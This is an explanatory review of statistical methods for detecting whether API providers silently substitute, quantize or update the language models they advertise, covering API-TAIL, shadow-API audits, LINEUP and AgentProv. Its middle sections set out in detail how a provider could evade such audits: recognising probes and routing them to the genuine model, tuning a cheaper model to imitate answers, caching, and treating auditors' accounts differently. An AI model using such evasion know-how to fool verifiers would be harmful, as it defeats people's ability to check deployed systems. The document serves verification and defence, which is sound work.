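A more sensitive test would catch more substitution but also flag more honest hosts. Zhang and colleagues measured this trade-off for their audit of gateways. With 80 probes, it flagged a completely different model 78% of the time and the same model at a slightly different temperature 8% of the time. It also flagged the same model 30% of the time after a large change in temperature, 60% under greedy decoding, and 61% when only the reasoning effort had changed. A gateway that changed only the reasoning effort would therefore fail nearly as often as one that replaced the model,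 although Zhang and colleagues present the first two rates as evidence that the audit responds to little besides a change of model.

Hosts of open-weight models make many such choices, including default system prompts and repetition penalties, and often document none of them. Honest hosts of the same model therefore produce different text.

Statisticians allow for legitimate differences between hosts with a composite null hypothesis, which is that the endpoint matches at least one of a set of legitimate configurations. A test can reject this hypothesis only by ruling out every configuration in the set. Gao and colleagues used a set of two in 2024. A larger set protects more honest hosts, but the rejection threshold must be high enough to accommodate the most unusual of them, which makes substitution by a dishonest host harder to detect.

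### Counting the answers that stand out

Mei and colleagues designed *API-TAIL*, published in October 2026, to test for partial substitution against a large composite null. Honest settings, such as a higher temperature or a repetition penalty, make the whole batch of answers slightly less probable under the named model. Partial substitution leaves most answers unchanged but adds a few very improbable ones. The verifier can therefore remove the shift that all the answers share, then count the answers that still stand out.

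The verifier runs each answer through a local copy of the named model and notes the surprisal of each token, which is minus the logarithm of its probability. The model's own probabilities also determine how much surprisal to expect at each position, and how much it should vary. For an answer of $L$ tokens, with surprisals $s_t$, expected surprisals $H_t$ and variances $\sigma_t^2$, all at temperature $T$, the score is

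$$z(T)=\frac{\sum_{t=1}^{L}\left(s_t(T)-H_t(T)\right)}{\sqrt{\sum_{t=1}^{L}\sigma_t^2(T)}}$$

This is the total excess surprisal, measured in standard deviations. An answer from the claimed model should usually score between −2 and 2. In a 30-token answer where the expected surprisal and the variance are both 1 at every position, the standard deviation of the total is about 5.5. A token with a one-in-a-thousand probability under that model has a surprisal of 6.9, which is 5.9 more than expected. Three such tokens in an otherwise typical answer give a score of 3.2.

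Next, the verifier fits a single temperature to the whole batch. From the values between 0.30 and 1.80, in steps of 0.01, it takes the one that brings the sum of the scores closest to zero:

$$\hat T=\arg\min_T\left|\sum_{r=1}^{N}z_r(T)\right|$$

If a host has raised the temperature, the fitted temperature rises too, and the answers look normal again. Fitting the temperature also roughly compensates for penalties and system prompts, although these are not really temperature changes. Substitute answers raise the fitted temperature only slightly. In one setting, it rose from 0.50 for a batch with no substitutes to 0.57 when a tenth of the answers came from another model, which was too little to make all of those answers look normal.

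Finally, the verifier counts the answers that scored above 3. To set a threshold for this count, Mei and colleagues generated answers from the named model in 16 to 19 legitimate configurations and simulated 2,000 honest audits of each. For each configuration, they found the count that 95% of honest audits did not exceed. They used the largest of these counts as the threshold, which came to between 5 and 8 answers out of 200.

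A count of odd-looking answers falls in proportion to the share of substituted requests, whereas the squared discrepancy falls with the square of that share. At 10% substitution, about 20 of 200 answers come from the other model, and each looks as odd as it would under full substitution.

Mei and colleagues tested the method on Qwen3.8-27B and Google's Gemma-4-31B-it, with short answers of up to 30 tokens and longer ones of up to 400. To simulate partial substitution, they mixed real API answers from other models with answers they generated locally from the named model. The main substitute for Qwen was its previous release, which is the same size. For Gemma, it was a model from the same family that is cheaper to run because it uses only part of its network for each token.

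| Model and answers | Highest false-alarm rate at any honest endpoint | Power at 10% substitution, 200 requests | Power at 10% substitution, 400 requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, short | 3.5% | 33% | 62% |
| Qwen, long | 0.2% | 69% | 93% |
| Gemma, short | 0.3% | 89% | 100% |
| Gemma, long | 6.9% | 100% | 100% |

The false-alarm rates come from the 26 endpoints that Mei and colleagues classed as plain honest, 17 for Qwen and 9 for Gemma. That classification relies largely on the hosts' own descriptions, and nobody outside the hosts knows which model each endpoint ran. If one of these endpoints had been sending a few requests to another model, its low score would be counted here as a correct result even though the test had missed a substitution.

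Substitutes from a different family were easy to find. Even at a 5% substitution rate, a 200-request audit detected DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash 56% to 96% of the time. The audit cost less than 16 cents in API charges and took two to eight minutes on one GPU.

On short answers, with the same number of requests, the two earlier tests never detected 10% substitution. However, Mei and colleagues had adapted both tests, setting thresholds that covered the whole set of legitimate configurations, whereas Zhu and colleagues had designed their test for a single reference with known settings. In the main comparison, Mei and colleagues also ran model equality testing with two answers per prompt, while its designers had used about ten. A separate check on Qwen with ten answers per prompt also produced no detections, even at 25% substitution.

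The composite null probably accounts for most of this. When Mei and colleagues removed only the temperature fitting from their method, its power fell to zero in three of the four settings. The earlier tests can still work well for a verifier who knows exactly how the host serves the model, but they work poorly when the verifier has to allow for every setting an honest host might have chosen.

*API-TAIL* can also miss nearly all substitutions, depending on where the substitute model is hosted. It could detect the previous Qwen release in long answers from one third-party host. With long answers from the developer's own platform, it caught none of the 10% substitutions using 200 or 400 requests, and at most 7% of substitutions at any share up to 25%. On short answers from the same platform, it caught 42% of the 10% substitutions. The model was nominally the same at both hosts, so the way the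 developer serves it must make its long answers look typical of the newer release. Collecting more answers didn't help because too few of them stood out.

The legitimate configurations include 8-bit and 4-bit versions, so a customer who paid for 16-bit weights would need another test to detect quantization. Like the rank-based test, the method requires a local copy of the named model, so only the developer can use it to check an endpoint that claims to serve GPT-5 or Claude.

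### Shadow APIs

Third-party services that claim to offer closed models without the official price, payment barriers or regional restrictions are known as shadow APIs. In March 2026, researchers at CISPA, a German research centre for information security, published an audit of them based on tests from September to December 2025. The current version of the paper contains several counts that are easy to confuse:

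| Count | What it refers to |
|---|---|
| 187 | Academic papers that used a shadow API |
| 17 | Shadow APIs that the researchers identified in those papers |
| 3 | Shadow APIs that they tested in depth |
| 24 | Endpoints in those tests, eight models at each of the three services |
| 11 | Endpoints that a fingerprinting tool matched to a different model (45.83% of 24) |
| 3 | Endpoints that it matched to the right model, but unusually loosely |

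The audit's failure rate of 45.83% is a share of endpoints, not calls, and covers only three of the 17 services, with no rate given for the other 14. SOCRadar, a security company, misreported this in a blog post as substitution in "nearly half of all calls across the 17 shadow APIs". The audit also does not show that the results of the 187 papers are wrong, because the researchers did not rerun the experiments.

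The fingerprinting tool, LLMmap, sends an endpoint a set of chosen prompts, compares the answers with a database of known models, and picks the closest match. The CISPA team tested LLMmap on six endpoints it had set up itself, three of them honest. LLMmap wrongly failed an honest endpoint 3% of the time and passed a substituted one 5% of the time. At that false-alarm rate, 24 honest endpoints would produce about one failure, so chance doesn't explain the 11 failures.

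It is less clear what the 11 endpoints were running. In four cases the match was a newer or larger model than the one requested. One service's GPT-5-mini looked like GPT-5, another's GPT-4o mini looked like GPT-4o, and Gemini 2.0 Flash looked like Gemini 2.5 Flash at two services. A host that wanted to save money would have little reason to make those swaps. Two other endpoints were advertised as GPT-5 but matched GLM-4-9B, a small Chinese model with open weights. Yet they scored only 2 to 8 points below official GPT-5 on AIME, a hard mathematics competition, and a model that small could hardly do so well. The match was also poor, since their answers were much further from GLM-4-9B's entry in the database than official GPT-5's answers were from GPT-5's entry. These two endpoints may have been running something that wasn't in the database.

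Substitution explains other failures much better. The model that one service offered as GPT-4o mini matched Qwen2.5-7B, a far smaller open model. Two services appeared to answer requests for DeepSeek's reasoning model with its ordinary chat model, and at one of them accuracy on AIME was 39 points below the official API's.

The researchers also ran model equality testing, using answers from the official APIs as the reference. The test rejected equality in 40 of 66 comparisons. This confirms that many endpoints differed from the official ones, though a rejection alone doesn't establish why.

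The paper's abstract reports fingerprint evidence "consistent with deceptive model claims" at some of the endpoints. Later, the researchers go further and argue that selling an endpoint under one model's name when its fingerprint matches another's establishes a deceptive claim. The abstract's more cautious wording suits the evidence better because the GPT-5 matches are doubtful. The researchers acknowledge that they had no direct knowledge of what the services were running.

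Some endpoints that passed or nearly passed the fingerprint check still performed much worse than the official API. The check correctly identified Gemini 2.5 Flash at all three services, though the match at one was loose. On MedQA, a set of questions from medical licensing exams, the official API scored 83.8%, while the three services averaged 37%. The researchers suspect that the services ran the genuine model with its reasoning switched off or sharply reduced. If so, the services had not replaced the model, and checking only its identity would have missed the drop in accuracy.

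## When can engineered evasion defeat a test?

Most of the audits described so far work only if the provider treats a probe like any other request. A provider engineering evasion knows or guesses what a verifier will send and makes its answers to those requests look right. Whether a test can still succeed depends mainly on how well the provider can distinguish the verifier's requests from everyone else's.

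### The provider's problem

Let $P(\cdot\mid x)$ be the old system's distribution of answers to a request $x$, and $Q(\cdot\mid x)$ the new system's. Ordinary requests follow some distribution $\mathcal{D}$. The verifier sends probes, computes a statistic $T$ from the answers, and reports a change if $T$ exceeds a threshold $c$, which an unchanged system would exceed with probability $\alpha$. The provider wants a $Q$ that meets two conditions:

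$$\Pr_{x\sim\mathcal{D}}\left[Q(\cdot\mid x)\neq P(\cdot\mid x)\right]\geq\epsilon\qquad\text{and}\qquad\Pr\left[T>c\right]\leq\alpha$$

The first condition is that the new system differs from the old one on at least a share $\epsilon$ of ordinary requests, counting only differences material to the verifier's claim. The new answers needn't be worse, since the provider may want a cheaper or newer system. The second condition is that the test flags the changed provider no more often than it would flag an honest one.

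The second condition constrains only $T$, a summary of the answers, so a provider can pass by matching the old answers to the probes or just the features of those answers that the test measures.

### Tests confined to known probes

Wu and colleagues give an equation for the most direct form of evasion, selective routing. The provider has the genuine model $P$, a substitute $R$, and a classifier $h$ that returns 1 for a request it takes to be a probe and 0 for any other. The answers then follow the distribution

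$$Q(\cdot\mid x)=h(x)\,P(\cdot\mid x)+\left[1-h(x)\right]R(\cdot\mid x)$$

If the verifier only uses prompts from a known, finite set $S$, the classifier can be a lookup, with $h(x)=1$ exactly when $x$ is in $S$. Every answer the verifier receives then comes from $P$, so the statistic $T$ has the same distribution as it would with an honest provider. The test's power, $\Pr[T>c]$, therefore equals its false-alarm rate, $\alpha$.

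Suppose a verifier sends 25 known prompts ten times each and accepts a 5% false-alarm rate. If the provider recognizes these prompts and answers them with the genuine model, the test flags the provider 5% of the time, whether the substitute answers none of the ordinary requests or all of them. Collecting 10,000 answers to each prompt would not change that rate. Random mixing of two models is easier to catch because some of the verifier's requests reach the cheaper model, so the verifier will eventually detect it by collecting enough answers.

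A concealed update can achieve the same result with a single model if $Q(\cdot\mid x)=P(\cdot\mid x)$ for every $x$ in $S$. The provider then needs no router and can retire the old model. But a model tuned to imitate another seldom matches it exactly, whereas a router returns the old model's own outputs.

According to Wu and colleagues, keeping the prompts secret helps only for a while. The list may leak, or the provider may work it out after seeing several audits. A verifier can also add a random element just before sending each prompt, so that the provider cannot prepare exact answers in advance. But the provider still sees each request before answering it and may recognise its type. If a verifier always asks for a random colour, in new words each time, the provider cannot look up the prompt in a stored list but can still use a classifier that recognises requests for random colours. Wu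 and colleagues therefore offer no guarantee against a provider that recognises audit traffic perfectly.

### Does an unlimited number of queries help?

Ristea and Mavroudis write that when a provider conceals an update, a verifier cannot determine whether it has reached the system it originally evaluated, "even with full access to the API and unlimited query budget". They assume that the provider knows the verifier's methods, or can infer them from public benchmarks, standard auditing practice and sources such as user request logs, so their claim does not rule out outside testing in general.

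Under that premise, a tester with an unlimited budget can only keep repeating requests the provider has prepared for. With selective routing, for example, this repetition can be useless.

A provider that imitates the old model can evade a test with unlimited samples only if it matches the old system exactly on the probes, or if the remaining difference doesn't affect the test statistic. *AgentProv* presents a test of which tool a model chooses when several would do the same job. The test uses a measure of distance that is zero only if the two systems choose with the same probabilities, so enough samples will reveal any difference on the probes. If the old system picks a particular tool 60% of the time and the imitation picks it 59% of the time, fifty samples from each would almost never separate them, but about 38,000 from each would do so four times out of five. Real verifiers can collect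 only a small number of samples, so a close match is usually enough to evade detection.

An unlimited budget would also let the verifier send other requests, including millions like those customers send. To pass, the provider would have to reproduce the old system's behaviour on those too. The verifier still couldn't tell whether the weights were the same, so Ristea and Mavroudis would be right that it cannot establish identity. But if the new system answered all those requests as the old one did, an auditor's findings about them, such as the refusal rate on ordinary requests, would still hold. The auditor could no longer say which configuration was running, but that matters much less than losing the findings would.

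Ristea and Mavroudis say more specifically, when discussing fingerprinting, that a provider can stay indistinguishable on probes it can identify. They advise verifiers to blend in with normal traffic by varying their locations, accounts and patterns of use. This advice would be pointless if a provider could defeat any number of queries of any kind.

### Imitation on held-out probes

*AgentProv*, published in September 2026, tested whether a model tuned to pass one set of probes also passes another. It used two models from Alibaba's Qwen2.5 series, with 1.5 billion and 7 billion weights. Each probe gives the model a routine task and several equivalent tools. For example, the model has to send a short greeting by email and can choose among tools named after Gmail, Outlook and a generic mail server.

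The researchers trained the smaller model to copy the larger one's choices on 48 of these tasks, then ran the test on those 48 and on 12 held-out tasks. The test found no difference between the models on the training tasks (p = 1.00) but rejected equality on the held-out tasks (p = 0.013). The smaller model had learned to match the larger one's choices on the training tasks without acquiring its general preferences.

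A p-value of 1.00 is a little odd. It means that practically every random reshuffling of the answers produced a distance at least as large as the observed one. Two batches from the same model would rarely agree so closely unless the model nearly always made the same choices on those tasks. A test that flags only large distances can't flag unusually close agreement.

The result on held-out probes is encouraging for verifiers, but it comes from a single pair of models of very different sizes. A p-value of 0.013 is low enough to reject at a 5% false-alarm rate, but not at the much stricter rate needed for continuous monitoring. A more capable substitute, or one trained on more tasks, might have been harder to detect.

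In the same paper, instructions alone did not help one model imitate another. The researchers gave two cheaper OpenAI models system prompts telling them to behave like their larger counterparts, with up to four levels of information about how the larger models chose. The test rejected both models at every level. Both were further from their targets with the most detailed information than with none. For GPT-5.4-mini imitating GPT-5.4, the measured distance rose from 0.000058 to 0.000105.

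*AgentProv* does not protect against a provider that recognises each probe and knows the genuine model's distribution of answers to it. The paper acknowledges that replaying those answers exactly would be undetectable, which is one reason to keep some probes private and compare their results with the public probes' results.

### Probes that look like ordinary use

Now suppose that the provider gives the old behaviour to any request it suspects of being a probe, and the new behaviour to the rest. Let $t$ be the share of probes that get the old behaviour, and $f$ the share of ordinary requests that do. The provider would like $t$ to be high, so that it passes the test, and $f$ to be low, so that most customers get the new system. If $\Pi$ is the distribution of probes, then whatever rule the provider uses,

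$$t-f\leq\mathrm{TV}(\Pi,\mathcal{D})$$

where TV is the total variation distance, the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to the same event. It is 0 if probes look exactly like ordinary requests and 1 if the provider can always tell them apart. The comparison has to include everything the provider can see, such as the account and the timing of the request as well as its text.

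The table shows how much ordinary traffic the provider can switch to the new system while giving 95% of probes the old behaviour.

| Total variation distance | Ordinary requests that must get the old behaviour | Ordinary requests that can get the new behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| 0.95 or more | None | 100% |
| 0.50 | At least 45% | At most 55% |
| 0.10 | At least 85% | At most 15% |
| 0 | 95% | 5% |

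If a provider can't tell probes from ordinary requests, it has to serve the old system to nearly everyone to make sure the verifier gets it. Similarly, if the verifier draws its probes at random from ordinary requests, a single model tuned to imitate the old one can match its answers on the probes only by matching them on ordinary requests too.

Bruckner's claim that full emulation amounts to running the genuine model is a version of this argument. His auditor can make recognition harder by rewording or translating "name a random colour" in countless ways and choosing the wording at the time of the audit. But the questions cover only ten tasks, all with one-word answers, and the auditor asks each question many times, so a provider could recognise the type of question without having seen the exact wording. Bruckner also hasn't tested whether rewording a question changes the distribution of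 answers, and leaves this for future work. Until someone tests it, an auditor can't safely compare answers to a new wording with a stored reference for the old one.

Verifiers also have a reason to prefer unusual probes, since they need many fewer queries if a prompt's output changes strongly in response to small changes in the model. However, Hoque, Riya and colleagues (2026) prove in *The Fingerprinting Paradox* that, for image classifiers, probes that are more sensitive to model changes than normal inputs are recognisable to at least the same extent.

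### A bound on undetected divergence

Fresh probes that the provider does not recognise can show that most ordinary requests get the old behaviour, but they can miss a difference on rare inputs. Zhou (2026), in *Governing Dynamic Capabilities*, uses a standard statistical bound to calculate how rare those inputs must be for the probes to miss them. In that paper, a checker tests whether someone has replaced an AI agent's declared model by rerunning that model on recorded inputs and comparing the results with the agent's answers.

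Let $p$ be the share of ordinary requests on which the new system diverges from the old. A probe drawn at random from ordinary requests passes with probability $1-p$, and $n$ independent probes all pass with probability $(1-p)^n$. If $p$ is large, a clean result is very unlikely. The verifier rules out every value of $p$ for which the chance of a clean result would be below some small $\alpha$, such as 1%. The values that remain satisfy $(1-p)^n\geq\alpha$, which gives

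$$p\leq 1-\alpha^{1/n}$$

with confidence $1-\alpha$. The confidence describes the method. If the true share were above the bound, fewer than one such audit in 100 would come back clean at 99% confidence.

| Fresh probes, all passed | Bound on diverging share at 95% confidence | Bound at 99% confidence |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 25.9% | 36.9% |
| 50 | 5.8% | 8.8% |
| 100 | 3.0% | 4.5% |
| 500 | 0.6% | 0.9% |
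| 5,000 | 0.06% | 0.09% |

(Zhou prints 8.9% for 50 probes at 99% confidence, but the formula gives 8.8%.)

For small shares, the bound at 99% confidence is close to $4.6/n$, so halving it takes twice as many probes. Fifty probes can rule out a wholesale replacement that changes most answers. Even 500 cannot rule out a change that affects up to about 0.9% of requests, which is about 9,000 a day on a service that handles a million.

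Those requests could all be on one subject. If medical questions make up 0.5% of a service's traffic, a new system that answered every one of them differently would still have an 8% chance of passing 500 randomly chosen probes. A verifier who cares about medical advice can draw all 500 probes from medical questions, so that the 0.9% figure applies to those questions alone, but this works only for subjects the verifier thinks of. Ruling out a divergence on one request in 10,000, on any subject, takes about 46,000 clean probes. If the behaviour depends on a phrase that only the provider knows, no practical sample of ordinary requests is likely to contain it.

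### What the bound assumes

The most important assumption is that every divergence is visible in the answer. The derivation treats a probe as something that passes or fails, but language models answer at random, and two systems with different distributions often give the same answer. Let $v$ be the probability that an answer fails the verifier's check when the new system does diverge on that request. The chance of a clean result is then $(1-vp)^n$, and the bound becomes

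$$p\leq\frac{1-\alpha^{1/n}}{v}$$

Zhou's formula is the case where $v=1$. If a divergence shows only half the time, 50 clean probes give a bound of 17.6% instead of 8.8%. The bound is almost useless for subtle changes. In the earlier example, a small change lowered the probability of "Hello" from 72.8% to 71.8%. A single answer would reveal that change about 1% of the time at best, so 500 clean probes would only rule out its presence in more than about 92% of requests. To detect such shifts, a verifier has to pool many answers and compare distributions instead of counting passes and failures.

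The verifier also has to decide what counts as a pass, which is difficult because an honestly served model can give different answers to the same prompt. Zhou sent each model the same prompt repeatedly at temperature 0 and measured the share of character positions at which two answers agreed. The average was 0.987 for Claude Haiku 4.5, 0.617 for GPT-4.1 and 0.169 for Kimi K2.5. A check strict enough to suit Claude Haiku 4.5 would fail an honest provider of Kimi K2.5 on nearly every probe.

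Loosening the check avoids false alarms but misses real divergences. Zhou suggests requiring a score of at least 0.98 for code and only 0.10 for prose. In the same experiments, answers from different models had an average score of 0.114, which is above the threshold for prose. The formula for the bound is the same at any threshold, but the bound covers only requests on which the new system's answer would score below the threshold. Five hundred passes at 0.10 may therefore be consistent with a completely different model.

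The bound also assumes that the provider does not recognise the probes. Recognition weakens the bound much as invisibility does, because a recognised probe passes no matter what the provider does to other requests. If the provider recognises nine probes in ten, 500 clean probes give about the same bound as 50 clean probes that all went unrecognised.

Fresh probes also need reference answers, which may be impossible to get for a closed model. With an open-weight model, the verifier can write a new prompt today and run the old weights on it. If only the provider has the old version, the verifier must collect the answers before the change, and can't get a reference for any new prompt once the provider has withdrawn that version. Probes collected in advance are already in the provider's logs, which Ristea and Mavroudis list among the sources from which a provider could infer a verifier's methods.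 These probes are "fresh" only in the sense that the provider has not distinguished them from other users' requests.

### Can a change affect only rare inputs?

The bound allows a change that affects only rare inputs, but such a change may be hard to make without also altering ordinary answers. Zhou tested this by putting three types of backdoor, a hidden behaviour triggered by a particular kind of input, into each of three open-weight models with 7 to 9 billion weights, then comparing the altered models' answers with the originals'. Ten prompts were enough to detect the alteration about 99% of the time on average. Zhou concludes that adding an effective backdoor by changing a model's weights "unavoidably" shifts its answers to ordinary inputs.

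The evidence doesn't fully support that conclusion. The average match between the altered models' answers and the originals' was 0.057, lower than the 0.114 between different commercial models in Zhou's other experiment. The prompts and models differed, so the two figures aren't strictly comparable, but a match that low suggests the training had changed the models' ordinary answers a great deal. A provider trying to evade a test would try to avoid such a large change. Zhou acknowledges that more sophisticated methods may produce changes that are harder to detect, and calls the limits of this kind of checking an open question.

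The argument also covers only changes to the weights. A provider can add a filter or routing rule that affects only a few kinds of request. OpenAI's disclosed rerouting of suspicious cybersecurity requests works roughly this way. An undisclosed rule of the same kind would not change the answers to ordinary probes, so a verifier could find it only by sending a request that triggered it.

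## Can tests from outside tell the three apart?

When a verifier finds a difference between an endpoint and a reference, the endpoint's answers can at most make one explanation more likely than another. They don't show what the provider advertised, how it classifies the new system or why it made the change.

### Different causes, same answers

Let $A$ and $B$ be two possible causes of a difference, and let $Q_A$ and $Q_B$ be the distributions of answers they would produce. If the verifier sends prompts $x_1,\dots,x_n$ and receives independent answers $y_1,\dots,y_n$, Bayes' theorem gives the odds between the causes:

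$$\frac{\Pr(A\mid y)}{\Pr(B\mid y)}=\frac{\Pr(A)}{\Pr(B)}\prod_{i=1}^{n}\frac{Q_A(y_i\mid x_i)}{Q_B(y_i\mid x_i)}$$

If $Q_A$ and $Q_B$ are identical, every factor in the product is 1, so the test leaves the odds unchanged, however many answers the verifier collects.

Undisclosed quantization can easily make the three indistinguishable to outside tests. Hosts that run the same 8-bit copy of a model on the same hardware and software produce the same distribution of answers, whether its use counts as an incidental change, a substitution or evasion. A verifier can check what each host advertised, but not why it chose 8 bits.

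Wu and colleagues acknowledge that text alone cannot prove the cause of a change or the intent behind it, and Chauvin and colleagues recommend using alerts from logprob tracking to start a closer investigation. In their later method, based on near-tied tokens, Chauvin and colleagues test only whether the model has changed. They count fine-tuning, quantization, distillation (training a smaller model to copy a larger one) and a new system prompt as changes.

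Most causes can produce many different distributions, however, and some patterns are more common under one cause than another. If a pattern appeared in 60% of substitutions and 20% of incidental changes, seeing it would triple the odds of substitution relative to incidental change. This factor of 3 is called a likelihood ratio. Researchers need many cases with known causes to measure one, but providers rarely confirm causes. For most patterns, a verifier can therefore only roughly estimate how much the odds should change.

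When a verifier compares different hosts of a model, a failed equality test barely helps tell the three apart, because nearly all hosts fail. Wu and colleagues tested six third-party hosts of a DeepSeek model, and the answers from all six differed detectably from those of DeepSeek's own API. A repeat test of DeepSeek's API against itself found no difference. Zhang and colleagues compared pairs of hosts for three open-weight models and could distinguish 14 of 15 pairs, including two hosts that both advertised an 8-bit version of Mistral Nemo. The exception was a pair of hosts serving Llama 3.3 70B in two different 16-bit formats. Zhang and colleagues attribute the differences to precision and low-level software, but they rely on the hosts' own listings, and the answers alone are also consistent with substitution.

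### Narrowing down the component

A verifier can sometimes tell changed settings from a changed model by running two tests with different sensitivities. *Contagious Fingerprints* (Tian, 2026) studies resellers that pass a customer's conversation to a model. Its method, LINEUP, sends the same conversation to the official model several times and checks whether the reseller's reply stands out from the official ones. LINEUP scores how typical a reply is, and the choice of score determines what the test can detect.

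In experiments with open-weight models, Tian ran the test with a score from a classifier trained to recognise models. It rejected 0 to 14% of sessions after a change in temperature, sampling cutoff, system prompt or precision, compared with 5 to 7% when only chance differed. With a score based on the claimed model's token probabilities, the test rejected every session in which the temperature had changed. So if the test rejects only with the probability score, the endpoint is probably running the right model with different settings.

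That can help a verifier decide whether a difference matters to a claim. It does not reveal the provider's motive, since a host can change a temperature setting by mistake or to get past an audit. The probability score also requires the model's token probabilities, which are not available for many closed models.

### Patterns that shift the odds

| Pattern | Suspicion it raises | Innocent explanation |
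|---|---|---|
| An abrupt, lasting shift | The provider has replaced the model | An ordinary update, new chips or new serving software |
| A shift that comes and goes with load | The provider uses a cheaper model at busy times | Larger batches, overflow servers with other chips, or a routing fault |
| A stable mixture of two kinds of answer | Partial substitution | An A/B test, a paused rollout or mixed hardware |
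| A match to a specific cheaper model | Substitution | Related models, an incomplete database or the conversation's history |
| A difference between accounts or regions | Special treatment for auditors | Staged rollouts, local law or account policies |
| A difference between recognisable and unrecognisable probes | Engineered evasion | Caching, training on public tests or the wording of the probes |

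An abrupt, lasting shift is the least useful pattern for telling the causes apart, because updates, substitutions and concealed updates can all begin on a particular day. Monitoring is also most likely to find this pattern. In their logprob survey, Chauvin and colleagues reported only large jumps from one day to the next, so a provider that changed models gradually over several weeks could have escaped notice. The date of a shift can still help identify its cause. If several hosts of an open-weight model change on the day its developer releases a new version, they have probably all installed it.

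A change in the answers that follows load is more suspicious, since a provider gains most from a cheaper model when the service is busy. But batches also grow at busy times, which changes how the chips round their calculations and can alter the answers. A routing fault can also look like rationing, as in 2025, when users took Anthropic's bugs for deliberate degradation. The verifier can check whether the answers at busy times match those of a particular other model or only vary more widely around the usual ones.

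Requests that reach a substitute may also come in runs, because a router often keeps a user on the same server. Zhang and colleagues simulated a gateway that sent 30% of its requests to a cheaper model and audited it with 80 requests. When the router chose independently for each request, the audit always detected the substitution. When the requests came in runs averaging 16, the audit detected it 77% of the time, and its nominal 95% confidence interval for the substituted share contained the true value only 35% of the time. A verifier who collects all 80 answers in one session could therefore badly misjudge how much traffic the substitute handles.

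A tester can infer little about motive from the share of unusual answers in a stable mixture, but repeating the measurement over several weeks helps. A rollout usually grows until it is complete, and an A/B test normally ends, whereas a reseller that substitutes a model to save money has no reason to stop. Mixed hardware can persist for years, but both kinds of answer it produces should be typical of the advertised model.

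### When an endpoint matches another model

A close match to a specific cheaper model is the best outside evidence of substitution, provided the verifier has ruled out near relatives. Zhang and colleagues tested 17 commercial and open models and could not reliably tell the claimed model from the substitute in 54 of the 272 possible pairings. Many of these pairings were of close relatives, such as two Qwen3 models.

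Xi shows how a weak match can mislead. APIs report how many tokens a prompt contains, which depends on the model's tokenizer. Xi sent the same short prompts to the anonymous model Ox Alpha and to several candidates. Two GLM models each reported exactly 75 tokens fewer than Ox Alpha on every prompt, as they would if they shared its tokenizer and Ox Alpha had a hidden system prompt. Three unrelated models also showed a nearly constant difference on short prompts. On a larger set that included long texts, the unrelated models' differences varied, while the GLM models' stayed constant. Even then, the token counts could not separate GLM-5.2 from GLM-5.3, because the two share a tokenizer. Xi's protocol allows "cannot attribute" as a verdict, which is better than naming the nearest candidate when no match is good.

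Conversation history can create a match too. Tian found that a model picks up some of another model's style when it continues a conversation the other model began. A classifier given only the continuation could identify which of ten models wrote the earlier turns 30% of the time, compared with 10% by guessing. An endpoint serving the advertised model might therefore resemble a cheaper model if the customer started the chat with the cheaper one. The effect was much weaker in GPT-6.1 Sol than in open-weight models.

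The same effect can hide a real substitution. Tian simulated a reseller that answered four turns with Claude Sonnet 5.5 and then switched to the cheaper Claude Haiku 5.5. A classifier recognised 87% of Haiku's replies as not Sonnet's when Haiku had written the whole conversation, but only 54% after the switch. Asking the model to identify itself did not help; DeepSeek V4.1 Flash called itself ChatGPT in 64% of fresh conversations.

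Tests can also wrongly report a substitution if the test and reference conversations differ in length. Tian asked models for random numbers in the middle of long conversations and compared the answers with those from fresh ones. The test wrongly flagged Claude Sonnet 5.5 in 28% of sessions and Gemma-3-27B in all of them. The digit Gemma chose most often had moved from 3 to 7. LINEUP avoids this mismatch because its reference replies continue the same conversation. In tests on two closed models, it flagged 5.6% of sessions without a substitution and caught 81% of substitutions after four turns.

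A time gap between the reference replies and the replies under audit may also cause false alarms. In an earlier run, Tian collected the references two to four days after the audited replies, and LINEUP flagged 3 of 24 honest Sonnet sessions. Tian advises collecting both in the same minute. This is sensible, but the run is weak evidence that the delay caused the false alarms, because a test with a 5% false-alarm rate would flag at least 3 of 24 honest sessions about 12% of the time.

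### Differences between accounts

A provider could route requests by account, giving auditors the genuine model and everyone else a cheaper one. Ristea and Mavroudis note that ordinary rollouts and account policies also depend on factors such as region, account age and price tier, so different results across accounts are hard to interpret if the auditor's account differs from the others in these respects.

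A verifier can rule out many of these explanations through the design of the test. Suppose it opens ten accounts under its own name and ten under other names, and matches them for region, age, tier and type of request. All ten accounts under its own name get the old model, and the other ten get a cheaper one. If an A/B test had assigned each account at random with equal probability, the chance of this exact split would be about one in a million. The provider must have used something that distinguishes the two groups. That could still be an innocent rule, such as a program that gives known research organisations access to an unfiltered model, so the verifier should look for a published policy before alleging evasion.

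### Public and private probes

Ristea and Mavroudis propose checking for engineered evasion more directly by dividing the probes into a public set and a private one. Anyone can use the public probes to repeat the audit, but the provider can also read them and tune its system to pass. The verifier keeps the other set secret and replaces its probes over time. If the provider has adapted to the public probes, the private ones will show a change that the public ones don't.

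They don't report a trial of the idea. In the closest experiment, from *AgentProv*, a small model trained to copy a larger one passed the test on the training tasks and failed it on the held-out tasks. That doesn't prove that the two sets differ, because the test may have more power on one of them, so the verifier should test the difference directly.

To do this, the verifier can write one pool of probes, choose at random which half to publish, and measure the change $d_i$ in the answers to each probe $i$ after a suspected update. The statistic is the gap between the two averages:

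$$\Delta=\bar d_{\text{private}}-\bar d_{\text{public}}$$

A permutation test that shuffles the labels "public" and "private" shows whether chance could explain the gap. Because the split was random, a gap that chance can't explain means the provider's system treats published probes differently. Evasion could cause this, but so could at least three other things.

Caching can make the answers to public probes differ from the answers to private ones. To save money, a server may store its answers to common requests and return them when the same request arrives again. Many people send the public probes, so their answers are likely to be in the cache. If the provider updates the model without clearing the cache, the public probes get old answers and the private ones get new answers. The verifier can check for this by repeatedly sending a public probe at a temperature that should produce varied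 answers. A simple cache would return the same text each time. Adding a random string to each prompt should also get past a cache that looks for exact repeats, provided the verifier has reference answers for prompts altered in the same way.

Chauvin and colleagues note that a provider could also cache logprobs deliberately to hide a change. They think caching them for every request would take too much memory to be practical, but a provider could do it for short requests. A verifier who finds a cache therefore still has to determine whether it is there to hide a change.

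Training on public tests can have a similar effect. Developers train models on text from the web, which may include published probes and their correct answers. An old and a new version could both have learned those answers and still differ on the private questions. This explanation works less well for probes with no correct answer, such as a request for a random colour, unless the old model's answers are online too. It doesn't work at all for probes the verifier published after the new model's training ended. An open-weight model's training must have ended by the time its weights were released, but for a closed model the verifier has to rely on the developer's dates.

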